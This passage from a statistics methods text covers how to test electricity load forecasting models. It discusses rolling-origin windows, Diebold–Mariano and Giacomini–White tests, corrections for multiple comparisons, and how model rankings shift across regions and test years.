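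In step 4, the researcher can use an expanding window, which keeps all the earlier months, or a sliding window, which drops the oldest month each time. In the example, the expanding window grows from 60 to 108 months, while the sliding window stays at 60. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, by Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, recommends expanding windows for short series. Sliding windows can help machine-learning models that learn only from fixed-length inputs and get no other information about time. The choice matters little for exponential smoothing, which gives old data little weight. A researcher with a short series can also start with an expanding window and switch to a sliding one once the window is long enough.

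Some monthly series are too short for testing over several years. With four years kept for training, the shortest series in the European monthly data leave one test year each, but the longest could leave 20. In total, the data contain 350 country-years for testing, ten times as many as the 2014 studies used.

The schedule of forecast dates can distort a test. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) describes a careful design with 48 weekly origins, 38 houses and forecasts for the next 30 days, or 54,720 forecasts per method. The code verifies that all methods cover the same combinations of house, origin and horizon. But all the forecasts come from one year in one city, and every origin is a Sunday, so the next-day scores measure accuracy only on Mondays. Spacing the origins eight days apart would cover every day of the week.

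The test should also last at least a full year, so that no single season decides the result, as *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) recommends. Rankings changed from month to month in the European results for 2014. Oreshkin and colleagues report that N-BEATS was the most accurate method in seven of the twelve months. ARIMA was one of the weakest methods over the whole year but came second in February, with a MAPE of 5.88% against 4.74% for N-BEATS.

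*Forecasting Day-Ahead Electricity Prices in the Integrated Single Electricity Market* (2024) tests every model on 11 separate quarters, using three lengths of training history for each. The 33 results per model let readers check whether the best model of 2020 was still the best two years later.

### Testing whether a difference could be chance

The Diebold–Mariano test is the usual way to compare two sets of forecasts. Let dₜ be the error of method A minus the error of method B for period t, as absolute, squared or percentage errors, and let d̄ be the average over n periods. The statistic is

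DM = d̄ / √(V/n), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

where γ₀ is the variance of dₜ, γₖ is the covariance between values k periods apart, and h is the horizon. The covariances are there because forecasts made several periods ahead overlap. A surprise in March affects both the forecast for March and any forecast for April that someone made before March.

In small samples this test finds differences too often. The standard correction multiplies DM by

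√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of a normal one.

Suppose a researcher has 12 monthly forecasts made two months ahead, and method B's MAPE is 0.40 points lower. The monthly differences in error have a variance γ₀ of 0.36, and the covariance γ₁ between consecutive months is 0.18. Ignoring the overlap between forecasts gives 0.40/√(0.36/12) = 2.31, with a p-value of 0.02. Allowing for it gives V = 0.72 and DM = 0.40/√(0.72/12) = 1.63. The correction factor is √(9.17/12) = 0.87, so the final statistic is 1.43, with a p-value of 0.18, and the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level.

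The correction is large for year-ahead forecasts. With 12 monthly errors at a horizon of 12 months, the factor is zero, so no lead can be significant. With the 49 origins of the earlier example it is 0.77, but the researcher then has to estimate 11 covariances from 49 values. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast evaluation tests and negative long-run variance estimates in small samples* that V is often negative in such cases, so its square root cannot be taken. Coroneo and Iacone study a version of the test that keeps its error rate correct even with few forecasts. When they applied it to surveys of professional economic forecasters, they found that part of the forecasters' apparent advantage over a simple random walk was spurious.

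A block bootstrap is an alternative for hourly data. ChandraMohan drew whole blocks of one or two weeks at random, 5,000 times, to preserve the dependence within each block, and counted a lead as clear only if both block lengths supported it. In week-ahead forecasts, Chronos-2 had a lower error than its predecessor, Chronos-Bolt, in 24 of 30 cases, but its lead was clear in only 12. Chronos-Bolt had a clear lead in two. None of these procedures can recover the yearly effect a(t) from a single year, because the data contain only one value of it.

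### Conditional tests and many methods at once

The Diebold–Mariano test asks which forecasts were more accurate on average. The Giacomini–White test can also ask whether something known at the forecast origin predicts which method will do better. In a simple version, the researcher regresses the later difference in errors on a variable z known at the origin,

dₜ₊ₕ = α₀ + α₁zₜ + error

and tests whether both coefficients are zero. Let z be 1 if load has recently shifted to a new level and 0 otherwise. Suppose SARIMA is 0.5 points better after a shift, a network is 0.5 points better in quiet periods, and the two situations are equally common. The average difference is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano test should find nothing. The Giacomini–White test can detect the pattern, which would let a forecaster switch between the methods. It needs enough periods of both kinds, however, and five years of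 monthly load may contain only one real shift.

The Giacomini–White test also treats the training window and the fitting procedure as part of the method. That suits a utility choosing a procedure for next year, but the test's theory requires a training window of limited length, so researchers should use a sliding window.

Comparing more methods makes it more likely that some differences will look significant by chance. Ten methods form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally accurate, tests at the 5% level would flag about two pairs on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/45 = 0.0011. A researcher who only wants to compare SARIMA with each of the other nine methods needs nine tests, so the threshold is 0.0056.

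The Friedman test instead ranks all the methods on each series and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. If they do, the Nemenyi test calls two methods different when their average ranks are at least

q √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

apart, where k is the number of methods, N is the number of series and q is a tabulated value. For ten methods and 35 countries, q is 3.16 and the required gap is 2.3 places. If the countries count as only three, it is 7.8 places out of a possible nine. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* adds that including many poor methods can widen the required gap and hide differences between the good ones.

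The Model Confidence Set lists all the methods that are statistically indistinguishable from the best on the available data. With few test years the list may include every method, which is a valid result.

### From one region to another

A significant result in one region applies only to that region and test period, because the test doesn't measure how the methods' relative accuracy varies between regions. Suppose one method's true advantage is normally distributed across regions, with a mean of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 0.6. The other method is then better in 37% of regions, and a long enough test in any of those would find a significant difference in its favor.

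Differences of this kind appear in American data. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting*, forecast hourly load on six grids at five horizons from one to seven days. They gave five neural networks only past load and the calendar. PatchTST is a transformer that divides the series into patches, iTransformer treats each variable as one unit, and the two state space models keep a running summary of the past. The table shows the number of horizons at which each type had the lowest MAPE.

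| Grid | PatchTST | State space models | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| California | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Midwest (MISO) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| New England | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Mid-Atlantic (PJM) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| New York | 0 | 5 | 0 |

PatchTST came first at every horizon in Texas and at none in New York, so a study of only one grid could have reached either result. The fifth network, an LSTM, did not come first on any grid, so its weakness is better supported than the order of the others. Hong and Lee suggest that PatchTST suits grids with very regular daily patterns, but six grids are too few to test that explanation. They also trained each network from a single random start, ran no significance tests and tested on only about seven months of data. Some of the winning margins were tiny, as in New England a week ahead, where PatchTST had a MAPE of 10.55% and a state space model 10.58%.

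The best model also varies among smaller areas. *A Meta-learning based Distribution System Load Forecasting Model Selection Framework* (2020) compared models on 846 forecasting tasks from local distribution networks. An LSTM was the best model most often, but on only 173 tasks (20%). On most tasks, the next few models were almost as accurate as the best one.

### Rankings that change with the dates

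The largest study of how test design affects rankings concerns air pollution. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva (2026) forecast daily particle levels one to seven days ahead at 425 European stations with SARIMA, XGBoost and a persistence forecast. They trained each model once in one design and refitted it monthly from a moving origin in the other, scoring the same dates in both. The most accurate model differed between the two designs at 35% of the European stations (95% interval 22 to 48%) and at 32% of 365 American stations.

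They then kept the moving origin and shifted only the refitting dates by 15 days. This changed the winner at 5% of the European stations, or at 23% when they compared nine models. When the shift also changed nearly all the dates being scored, the winner among the nine changed at 86% of the stations. With that many models of similar accuracy, the choice of test dates largely determined which one came first.

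The winners changed easily partly because the models differed little in accuracy. The researchers could reject equal accuracy at only 83 of the 425 stations, and rankings changed less where the models clearly differed. Each station also had only about 24 forecast origins, one per month for two years. Load has stronger weekly and yearly patterns than particle pollution, so the percentages may not apply to load forecasting.

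The study that prompted this work, *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026), calls for more caution. In a single test on 2023, XGBoost's errors were 23 to 30% lower than those of persistence. In tests from monthly origins in 2020 to 2023, its error was 19% higher than that of persistence one day ahead, and SARIMA beat it at all seven horizons. García Crespi and colleagues call this a reversal of rankings, but they did not run SARIMA in the first test, and the two tests cover different years. When Monahan and da Silva reran the comparison at the same station, the winner did not change.

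For electricity, *A Statistical Framework for District Energy Long-term Electric Load Forecasting* (2025) comes closest to showing that the test year matters. A GAM combined with SARIMA predicted a university campus's load well when trained on six years of data and tested on one, but poorly when trained on one year and tested on 11. The shorter training history may explain part of the poor result. For another campus, the paper acknowledges that one cannot tell from the first year's errors which model is best for later years.

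Researchers can exploit this instability by choosing which data sets to publish. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 methods on 13 data sets from fields such as retail, tourism and traffic. By picking the four data sets most favourable to a given method, a researcher could make any of six methods look the best and put any of ten in the top three. Testing on six data sets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. ETS and a neural network, NHITS, tied for the best median rank, but the rank of ETS varied less between data sets.

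Rankings can be stable when a comparison covers many series. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) compares 24 methods on the demand of individual buyers in an online marketplace. The rankings at six and twelve months had a correlation of 0.98, and keeping only one random forecast origin per buyer gave the same average agreement with the full ranking. Much of the luck in individual series cancels out across thousands of buyers, but a national load forecaster has only one series.

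### Choosing regions and reporting the results

Researchers should choose regions before seeing any results, and choose them to differ in ways that could affect the ranking.

| Trait | Why it matters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Decides whether load peaks in summer, in winter or in both | Texas, PJM |
| Size | Large areas average out local weather | MISO, New England |
| Heating | Electric heating ties winter load to temperature | France, in contrast to Italy |
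| Solar share | Rooftop panels lower and reshape daytime load | South Australia, California |

According to *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026), PJM's load peaks at about 118 GW in summer and 105 GW in winter, while Texas has a single summer peak of about 80 GW. Peak load in both regions varies widely from year to year, so testing on a single year is especially risky there.

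An input can also improve forecasts in one region but not in another, so a result from a single region may not hold elsewhere. When Hong and Lee added observed weather to one state space model, its day-ahead MAPE fell from 5.86% to 3.62% in New England but rose from 3.38% to 3.51% in California.

The comparison should then report results by region and year, not only as one average. In this invented example, each figure is SARIMA's MAPE minus the network's, so positive values favour the network.

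| Region | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, electric heating | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hot, air conditioning | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mild, much rooftop solar | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The network leads by 0.2 points overall, but SARIMA won in all three regions in 2022, so the regional results don't appear to be independent. Treating the 15 cells as independent gives a 95% interval of −0.1 to 0.5 for the average lead. Treating the five yearly means as the observations gives a more realistic interval of −0.5 to 0.9. A utility whose customers use electric heating can look at the first row of the table, where the network did best, but five years are too few to be sure that this row differs from the others.

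### Old test years when demand is changing

Old test years such as 2012 can still be relevant to a utility planning for 2027. Rooftop solar, heat pumps and data centres have changed load since then, and the best method may have changed too, but this is a stronger argument against old training data than against old test years. Rolling-origin evaluation refits each procedure to the data available at the time and tests whether it could forecast the following year. Years with a recession, a pandemic or an energy crisis are valuable test years because they show how well each procedure forecasts when conditions change.

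Recent years can still count for more. With a weight w for each year, the effective number of years is (Σw)²/Σw². If each year has 20% less weight than the one after it, ten test years count as 7.3, a modest loss in exchange for more relevant results. The researcher should fix the weights before seeing the errors. If one method's lead grows steadily over the decade, the yearly figures are more useful than any average.

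Data from regions where an expected change has already happened can partly replace a grid's older data. For a grid that is expected to add much more rooftop solar, South Australia's recent load may be a better guide than that grid's 2012 load.

Historical tests cannot show how a forecasting model will handle a change that has not yet occurred. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that even rolling-origin evaluation will grossly underestimate the error if load shifts abruptly only after the test period.
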